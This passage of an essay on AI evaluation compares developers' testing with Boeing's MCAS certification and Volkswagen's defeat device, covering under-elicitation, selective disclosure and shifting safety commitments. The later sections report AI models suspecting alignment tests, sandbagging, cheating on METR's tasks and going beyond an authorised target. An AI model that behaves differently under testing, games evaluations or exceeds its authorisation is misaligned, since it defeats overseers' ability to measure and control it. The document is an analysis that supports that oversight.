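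The change made a pilot's reaction time more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved just over one degree. It would move the full 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds, before a pilot who took ten seconds had responded. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but it did not tell the FAA, and it did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the redesign.

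The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it, and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took much longer to respond. So the standard was partly at fault, and an honest manufacturer could have followed it and still built a dangerous aircraft.

The review team also found that the FAA's information about MCAS became outdated because Boeing did not update some certification documents as the design changed. Separate FAA groups each received only part of the information, and nobody there had all of it. The team thought that FAA engineers who knew the details would probably have demanded a formal paper on how Boeing would show that this new use of the stabiliser was safe. Such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which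 pilots use to raise the nose. The removal of MCAS from the manual also left the FAA board that assesses pilot training without the facts it needed.

### Pressure on the people who acted for the FAA

Boeing's authorised representatives noticed several of the problems. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, another representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues discounted those concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it.

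The representatives also stayed silent about other defects. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that a light meant to warn when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. A representative accepted a plan to leave the repair until 2020, and by the time of the Lion Air crash Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Not all of these omissions broke a rule, because the representatives often had no duty to pass on what they knew.

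In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39% said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the survey to the committee. The percentages describe perceptions, so they don't show how many certification decisions the pressure changed, and the committee's summary doesn't give the number of respondents. But the survey took place when work on certifying the MAX was at its height, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review separately heard reports of undue pressure on the same staff.

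The FAA knew about the conflict before the survey. In a December 2015 settlement, it had barred the two most senior people in Boeing's unit from advocating for the company. But the rule covered only those two, and could not protect an engineer whose colleagues wanted to keep to the schedule. Managers on the MAX programme had a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with restricted stock options after the aircraft's first flight.

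The FAA had a weaker version of the same problem. In a draft 2020 survey of its safety staff, 56% of those in the aircraft certification service believed outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes managers who overruled the FAA's technical experts and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on the 787. Moving a decision from a company to a government agency therefore doesn't guarantee independence, especially if the agency's leaders see the company's commercial success as part of their job.

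### What Congress changed in 2020

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and did not let it fly again in the United States until November 2020. Meanwhile, it appointed a board of independent experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesigned software. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020.

The act kept delegation but changed its terms in ways that respond quite directly to the MCAS case. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any safety-critical system that acts without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail, and must keep that information up to date. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf, whereas Boeing previously chose them itself. Supervisors who interfere with those employees face penalties. The agency must also check a manufacturer's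 assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

The act also created an expert panel to review companies with delegated powers. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024 that it had found a disconnect on safety between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company. Boeing had reorganised its certification unit, which made retaliation harder, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. Three years of reform had reduced the pressure on the people who judged Boeing's designs, but they still worked for Boeing, which was the source of that pressure.

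A month before the panel reported, a door plug filling an unused doorway had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. This was a manufacturing failure, so it is little evidence of whether the FAA now certifies designs better. But it showed that a law written in response to one accident can leave the manufacturer's other weaknesses in place.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

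American regulators relied on a laboratory test to measure emissions. A technician puts the car's driven wheels on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The pattern is public, and it has to be the same for every car so that the results can be compared.

Volkswagen's software could easily recognise a laboratory emissions test, because the car's wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers, and its speed follows a published curve. According to the notice of violation that the EPA sent to Volkswagen in September 2015, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When the readings matched a test, the car ran its emission controls fully. Otherwise it reduced them, and the engine emitted far more nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. Engineers call such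 software a defeat device. Volkswagen's guilty plea to criminal charges in the United States in 2017 established that it intended to deceive.

Even an independent laboratory would not have caught Volkswagen's software by repeating the official test. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, tested two of the cars at its own laboratory, and both passed easily.

### The road tests that exposed the gap

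The discovery came from a small project whose organisers were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to know how European diesel cars sold in America performed on the road. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who did the work at West Virginia University, date the first contact to November 2012. They proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000.

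Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable instruments that measure exhaust gases as the car drives. They followed five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road, and also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Their report labels the cars A, B and C, but Thiruvengadam (2019), another member of the team, later identified them in slides as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

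| Car | Exhaust treatment | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes | Nitrogen oxides in California's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Trap that stores nitrogen oxides | 15 to 35 times the legal limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than half the limit |
| BMW X5 | Urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly rural route | Not tested |

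On the long drive, the Passat emitted an average of 0.26 grams per kilometre, six times the limit and about 16 times its laboratory result. The team had ruled out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered the road results because diesels usually emit more from a cold start. The BMW mostly met the limit with the same kind of exhaust treatment as the Passat, so the limit was achievable in ordinary driving.

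Thompson and colleagues cautiously confined their findings to the three cars. The Passat had met the limit at a steady speed on flat motorway. Poor engineering could have caused a gap between laboratory and road emissions, and tests of three cars from two manufacturers can't establish the cause.

Volkswagen recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software, but California regulators retested them and still found high emissions. The company admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 models. Later that month, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that the EPA credited the university's study with raising the question. Thiruvengadam wrote that the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated, California "carried the torch", and luck played a large part. The outside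 researchers found the anomaly for less than the price of many luxury cars, but getting the explanation took another 16 months and an authority that could block sales.

### Europe's on-road tests

European regulators already knew that laboratory tests made diesel cars look cleaner than they were on the road. In October 2014, the ICCT published on-road measurements of 15 diesel cars from Europe and the United States, covering 97 trips and 6,400 km (ICCT, 2014). Nearly all of the European data came from members of the working group preparing on-road tests for the European Union, so the reform was under way before the scandal broke.

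Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass an emissions test on public roads, measured with portable instruments, as well as the laboratory test. The route and traffic can vary within set limits, so software can't match the trip to one known speed curve. The EU at first allowed diesel cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later reduced this to 1.43 times.

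Road measurements since then indicate that diesel cars approved under the new rules emit much less nitrogen oxide than the diesels sold just before them. The tests probably explain much of the drop, because manufacturers had to fit treatment systems that worked outside the laboratory. Prosecutions, city restrictions on diesels and a loss of buyers after the scandal also contributed. The tests cover only a set range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and some cars emit considerably more outside it. Manufacturers can still optimise for the test, but their cars now have to keep emissions low over a much wider range of driving.

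### What carries over to frontier AI

An AI developer's internal safety team does roughly the same job as Boeing's authorised representatives, under similar pressure from launch dates. But the representatives were legally agents of the FAA and could have taken their concerns to an FAA office. Safety researchers at AI developers usually have neither that legal role nor such an office, so the pressure probably affects them at least as much. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that delegated staff be able to speak to the FAA's engineers without fear of punishment, and that manufacturers have a safety group separate from the designers, with the authority to influence the design. AI developers could set up such a group without waiting for a law, but protected contact with a regulator would require one with enough experts to understand the concerns staff raise.

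Like MCAS, an AI model can change after its evaluation, including when the developer adds tools or loosens safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption no longer holds. This is a sensible response to the failure at Boeing, where the FAA kept relying on an outdated description of MCAS. It is harder to apply to AI because further training can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developer neither intended nor noticed, whereas Boeing's engineers knew which function they had changed. Evaluators would therefore need to hear about every substantial change, not just those the developer considers relevant, and would probably have to repeat some tests.

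There is no good public evidence that a frontier developer has deliberately built a model to cheat in safety tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars. But even if the developer is honest, a model may work out for itself that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research had this worry about Claude Sonnet 4.5. Investigators could find the instructions that recognised the test in Volkswagen's software, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way. The road tests of Volkswagen's cars showed that evaluators should vary the conditions and make them resemble ordinary use, and this applies to AI whether or not anyone suspects the developer.

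Anyone with an account can test a public AI model, just as the West Virginia team could obtain and test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission. Such tests can be cheap, and the prospect of them gives a company some reason to be careful about its claims. However, the West Virginia engineers could compare their measurements with a legal limit of about 0.043 grams per kilometre and report that the Jetta exceeded it by at least 15 times, whereas no law sets a comparable figure for how much help a model may give to someone planning a cyberattack. Developers' own thresholds are mostly in words that need interpretation, so an outsider who gets a worrying result can start an argument but usually can't prove a violation.

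Outsiders also normally get a model with its safeguards on, so their tests can understate what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. They cannot test a model that the company uses only internally. A prototype car does little harm to the public while it sits in a laboratory, but an AI model can cause harm before release, as the Hugging Face breach did during OpenAI's own testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that audits cover internal use, which requires access that only the developer or a law can give.

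Excess diesel pollution builds up over years, so exposing Volkswagen in 2015 still prevented a good part of the harm. With the MAX, the first clear warning from ordinary service was a crash that killed 189 people. A dangerous AI model could also cause serious harm before there is a clear warning, and if its developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw the copies people have downloaded. This is a strong reason not to rely only on tests of released products, even though they worked well for cars.

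## Testing too weakly or claiming too much

Volkswagen needed hidden software to keep its cars under the emissions limit in laboratory tests. A developer whose model is close to a capability threshold can get a reassuring result more easily, because a dangerous capability test finds only what the testers manage to draw out of the model. If they don't try hard enough, the result understates what the model can do, a problem called under-elicitation. Crossing a threshold may require the developer to add safeguards, turn away customers or delay a release, which gives it a financial reason to stop looking once the result is acceptable. It also has reasons to exaggerate the model's abilities, since a model that sounds powerful, or even dangerous, attracts customers and investors.

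### How a result stays below the line without a lie

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has promised to add expensive safeguards if its model solves 50% of the tasks in a cyberattack test. On the testing team's first attempt, the model solves 38%. The team notices that the model loses track of long tasks and improves its method, and the score rises to 47%. The launch is close and the score is below the threshold, so the team stops. Another month of work on tools and prompts would have raised the score to 56%.

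The team can truthfully report that the model scored 47% and did not reach the threshold in its tests. It would be a mistake to treat 47% as the most the model can do, because the last improvement added nine points and there was no reason to think another would add nothing. OpenAI's playbook for evaluators calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure".

The bias comes from how the team decides when to stop. If the first attempt had given 52%, the team would probably have searched for errors that inflated the score, such as leaked answers. A team that looks for errors only when scores are high will mostly leave in the errors that make a model look safe, even if it does every individual check honestly. A developer can reduce the problem by deciding in advance how much work the team will do, or by acting well below the threshold, say at 35% in this example.

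Under-elicitation is different from sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might cause its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning contained signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison runs, so its good behaviour may be less reassuring than it looks. Better tools and prompts can fix under-elicitation, but they may not reveal an ability that a model is hiding, and the developer may be deceived too.

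### How much effort and scoring rules change results

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the choice of scoring rule can change a model's result. METR published the result under each option for handling the tasks on which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
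| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks measure reliably |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, so the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR's standard rule is defensible, because a model that steals the answer has not done the task. But the rule also gives the lowest estimate, and a developer could have published only that estimate and still reported an accurate number. Cheating had a smaller effect for GPT-5.4, where METR's estimate fell from about 13 hours to 6 after reviewers disqualified successes obtained by cheating.

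Scores can also depend on how much effort testers put into bringing out a model's abilities. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the software around the model condensed its earlier work, which helped it keep track of long tasks. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of developers' reports on models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, lists larger differences in scores. Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

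AI Lab Watch acknowledges that it cherry-picked these examples. Anthropic says its scores aren't directly comparable with METR's, and Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous cyber capabilities anyway. To its credit, DeepMind made its correction itself.

The number of attempts allowed can make a large difference to a test result even if the model and tools are the same. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task would pass it about 65% of the time. Ten tries are realistic for an attacker who can check privately whether each one worked. A single attempt may be the fairer measure if a failure would set off an alarm.

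None of this evidence proves that a developer held back on purpose. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out for itself. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI, puzzled by the result, built its own set-up, which kept the model's reasoning between steps and condensed long interactions. So a test can badly understate a model's ability even when, as here, the developer wants a high score. But OpenAI looked into this score because it was disappointing, and outsiders can't tell whether a surprisingly low score on a weapons test gets the same attention.

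### What reviewers asked of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

OpenAI's 2025 tests of its freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b are a good case for studying elicitation because OpenAI published its replies to outside critics of its method. According to the model card, staff imitated a capable attacker by training the model to comply with unsafe requests, then training it further on biology or hacking tasks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these versions did not reach the High threshold for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity.

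The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour Q&A with the staff who designed the method. OpenAI limited them to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to release the model.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baselines on three other biology tests but not on this one, so METR thought ProtocolQA might decide whether a model counted as High. It asked OpenAI to retrain gpt-oss on material closer to the test. OpenAI added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted mistakes, and built a similar new test with questions that were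 not available online. The retrained gpt-oss still scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA, which makes the conclusion that it did not reach High more credible than it was before the review.

OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. It counts nine of METR's 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may come from an urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly adopted. OpenAI declined to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one in every test, because it expected little further gain. That may be right, but OpenAI's interest in the outcome makes its judgement less convincing.

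METR had more serious concerns about the threshold itself. It asked for clear criteria for a High rating, and OpenAI replied that it considers test results, threats and safeguards together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Setting thresholds in advance is a good way to avoid stopping at a convenient score, but outsiders can't tell how far a model fell short if the thresholds are secret.

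On the whole, the review is evidence in OpenAI's favour, because a company that only wanted low scores probably wouldn't ask critics how to raise them and then follow most of their urgent advice.

### What developers conclude from their scores

AI Lab Watch's main complaint is that developers rarely explain why their results indicate safety. OpenAI said that some of its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported strong biology results for o3, many of them as good as experts' or better, without saying what result would show that a model had crossed that threshold. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had done so well on one biology test that the test could no longer rule out danger. It then used the test for the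 Claude 4 models without repeating the warning. Readers of such reports can't tell how the developer got from the scores to its conclusion, or whether higher scores would have changed that conclusion.

Conclusions become harder to explain as models outgrow the tests. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

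Five employees at first chose a higher answer. After contacting them to clarify, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think the company had pressed people hard. But Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied danger, much as the team in the invented example would have rechecked only a high score. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

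*Parv Mahajan's Shortform* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 5 was probably less dangerous in biology than Mythos 5. Opus 5 had matched or beaten Mythos 5 on nearly every automated test. Anthropic skipped studies with human participants for lack of time, and relied partly on an early checkpoint's poor work on one long biology task. Mahajan agrees with Anthropic's conclusions but thinks it held them too confidently. Both criticisms are evidence of weak reasoning, but neither shows that Anthropic released a model it should have held back.

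### Safeguards without proof, and promises that change

Developers have sometimes applied stronger safeguards before they knew that a model needed them, which suggests that they do not always want low results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. The company had not established that the model required them, and called the decision "precautionary and provisional". OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical for cybersecurity.

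Developers also gain much less from weak testing if a rule requires safeguards unless they can rule out danger. In the invented example, the team could not rule out a true ability above 50% from a score of 47% after rapid improvement, so it would have to add the safeguards or test more.

Precaution helps only if the safeguards work. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons got worse as a result, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

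The developer can also change the rule. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 without fully defining ASL-4. (The reporter disclosed funding from an organisation that has invested in Anthropic.) Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. But Anthropic had also promised to define "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the threshold, and the new policy did not include them in detail. Without those tests, the company has a lot of room to decide that a model is below a threshold described only in words.

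A larger change came in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. One reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer that pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead. But the pledge was most valuable as protection against competitive pressure, and the new policy lets Anthropic continue development when that pressure is strongest.

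Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company created to hold it accountable. The Trust can also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but had not done so for the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) later published reviews of two of the report's sections. Some revision is sensible, because developers wrote these policies for models that nobody had yet seen. Outsiders have more reason to be suspicious if a developer relaxes a rule just as one of its models is about to trigger it.

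### Why a developer might exaggerate

A dramatic warning gives a company free publicity and signals to investors that it has something its rivals lack. Restricting a model to selected customers can make it seem more valuable. Warnings may also encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. *Against credulous AI hype* alleges that Anthropic published claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before selling shares to the public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's approach with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2 because it might produce disinformation and spam.

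David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said research on AI scheming used a flawed method "effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind said most papers on scheming lacked basic scientific rigour. Their criticism is partly about poor science, which can make models seem either more or less dangerous than they are.

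A false claim about a model's ability can be an honest mistake, and so can a low test score. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes PaLM, a Google model that looked better on paper than in use. It did worse than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for most purposes, partly because prompting for step-by-step reasoning, which usually improves a model's answers, often made PaLM's worse. People can accuse the same company of hiding a model's dangers and of inventing them, and find a plausible financial motive for both, so only evidence about the model can show which accusation is right.

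### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and described "a striking leap" in its scores on many tests. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available because of the increase in its capabilities, according to the system card, which Trent quotes in *Anthropic's Mythos* while asking whether the announcement was hype. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software.

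*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises in UK AISI's own tests. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. It was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI has no product to sell, and its results support Anthropic's claim that the model was a large advance.

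However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results may also understate the model's ability, because its performance was still improving at the largest budget tested. A newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a previously unsolved one in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

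Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development (turning a known weakness into an attack). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were roughly equal because they had looked at an early version of Mythos or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Some of Epoch AI's data came from the developers, but UK AISI also found that both models substantially exceeded its earlier estimates of progress.

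The evidence for a leap in finding new weaknesses is weaker. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 262% above the 2025 level in May 2026, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so people may have just searched much harder. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic had showcased. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one low-severity weakness and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage here is probably that it produces fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Anthropic's warning was therefore well founded on exploits but probably too broad on discovery.

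These tests can't settle whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of this class of model with safeguards, as *Behold Mythos!* describes. We would expect this from a company that needed time to build the safeguards, but also from one that wanted two months of publicity.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra claimed a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, reports two results. Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, with a set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra still scored 96.7% in this second set-up with its reasoning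 effort switched off, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. So the software around the model affected the score more than reasoning effort did.

Both scores are genuine. By the standards in OpenAI's own playbook, 99.9% is evidence of what Astra can do with strong support, while 62.7% is the number to use when comparing it with other models given the same set-up. Press reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. TNW acknowledges making this comparison, which makes Astra's score look about 13 times as high as Sol's. The like-for-like ratio is about eight, which is still a very large improvement.

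OpenAI's launch post also reported a new safety test based on the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. UK AISI, using different tests, found cases in which Astra acted outside its task. The results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's 0% would overestimate Astra's safety.

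### How to tell a warning from promotion

The most useful evidence comes from outsiders who reproduce a developer's finding with tests the developer did not design, as UK AISI did with Mythos Preview. This works best when the developer's claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "can complete a 32-step attack without help". "Too dangerous to release" is harder to test because it doesn't specify the danger or how much of it would be acceptable.

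Bad news that a company volunteers is stronger evidence of candour when it doesn't help sell the company's products. A warning that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking also advertises the model, so the Mythos announcement is weaker evidence than Anthropic's disclosure of the gap in its classifiers.

A company that restricts a model for safety should be able to say in advance what would make a wider release acceptable. It should then release the model when those conditions are met, not when a rival launches something similar, and apply the same standard to its next model. If it later sold an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the original warning would look like promotion unless the company had new evidence that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

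Outsiders can also compare how much effort a developer puts into tests that help sales and tests that could block them. If a model gets specially adapted software and a large budget for a prestigious benchmark, it should get at least as much help in a test of whether it can assist with a biological weapon. Developers could make this comparison easy by publishing the tools, number of attempts and budget for both kinds of test.

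## Which test results developers publish

Developers mostly decide for themselves how much of their testing the public gets to see. Selective disclosure means publishing part of what you know when the missing part would change a reader's judgement. A developer can do this without making a false statement, and sometimes without meaning to, for example because its staff ran out of time. It can take six forms:

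- The developer releases a model with no report at all.
- It publishes the report late, after people have started using the model.
- It leaves out a test, so that it runs ten and reports nine.
- It reports a result without the method. Readers may not learn, for instance, whether the model's safeguards were on during the test.
- It chooses a favourable comparison, such as a rival's outdated score.
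- It draws a reassuring conclusion that its evidence does not support.

Anyone can notice a missing or late report, and an expert who reads closely can often spot a missing method or an odd comparison. But outsiders usually learn that a test was omitted only if an insider talks or a court obtains the records, so the studies of published reports described below cannot count omitted tests.

### Why silence ought to count as bad news

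In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to expect sellers to publish even unflattering results voluntarily. Suppose many companies sell AI models, each company knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and buyers pay more for safer models. If no company published its score, buyers would assume the average, 50. Companies with scores above 50 would then gain by publishing them. Buyers would conclude that the remaining companies scored between 0 and 50, and assume 25. Companies above 25 would then gain by publishing, and so on, until only companies with the worst score had nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for frontier models, buyers would treat a missing result as the worst possible result, and nobody would need to demand system cards.

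The argument depends on several conditions, none of which fully holds for AI models. Buyers must know that the seller has the result. The seller must be able to publish it at little cost and be unable to lie about it. Buyers must notice when the seller doesn't publish, and think less of the product for it. They must also care about the result and agree on which results are good.

Outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this uncertainty is enough to stop the unravelling. If only half of the companies in the example have tested their models, a silent company might have a bad result or no result, so buyers can't assume the worst. On the same scale, they would value a silent company's model at about 41, and any company that scored below that would do better to keep quiet.

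A developer can honestly report a score that misleads buyers, because its tests may not bring out everything the model can do (under-elicitation). Some results would also help attackers or rivals if published.

There is some evidence that users don't penalise silence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compared the popularity of freely downloadable models with the depth of their documentation, and found that one explained less than 1% of the variation in the other. How much a card disclosed about safety depended more on which company wrote it. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked 14 widely used image and video generators for published tests concerning children and sexual content. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card at all, and they are among the most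 widely deployed. (The study warns that a company without a card may still have safeguards.)

The last condition probably fails most badly for dangerous capabilities. Someone who wants help with spreadsheets has little reason to pay more for a model that is worse at virology, because the harm from misuse would mostly fall on other people. A security firm that wants to use a model would welcome a high score on a hacking test, while a hospital that might be attacked with it would be worried by the same score.

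Unravelling may work better where buyers ask questions. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than those selling to consumers. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A corporate customer can refuse to sign a contract until it gets an answer, but it is much more likely to ask about its own data and costs than about biological weapons.

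### The missing and late reports of 2025

In late March 2025, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model, without publishing a model card. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art, and that this model almost certainly qualified.

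Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* on 16 April 2025. In it, the company said that it publishes one detailed technical report per model family, after general release, and that separate reports on dangerous capabilities would follow, including one soon. Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google kept some safety findings for a separate audit. According to Fortune, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and saw a "race to the bottom" on transparency. Google told the magazine that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments.

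Google DeepMind published the fuller model card, with results from chemical and biological tests, on 27 June, about three months after the preview. In August, British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust over the delay. It replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders had tested the model, Fortune reported. The reply only partly addresses the complaint about late publication, because outside testing does not by itself make the results public.

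OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, also without a card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to an extract in AllSides (2025). This excuse has some merit, because full tests of a weaker model may add little if the company has already tested a stronger one and found it safe enough. But OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models, particularly at programming, and a short card could have shown readers that the model was weaker in the areas that matter for safety.

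Google's fuller report was due only once Google stopped labelling a model a preview, and OpenAI's card was due only if OpenAI classed the model as frontier. People can use or misuse a model whatever its label, so a promise to publish is worth more if someone other than the developer defines which models it covers, or if the definition is precise enough to check.

### What reviews of published reports have found

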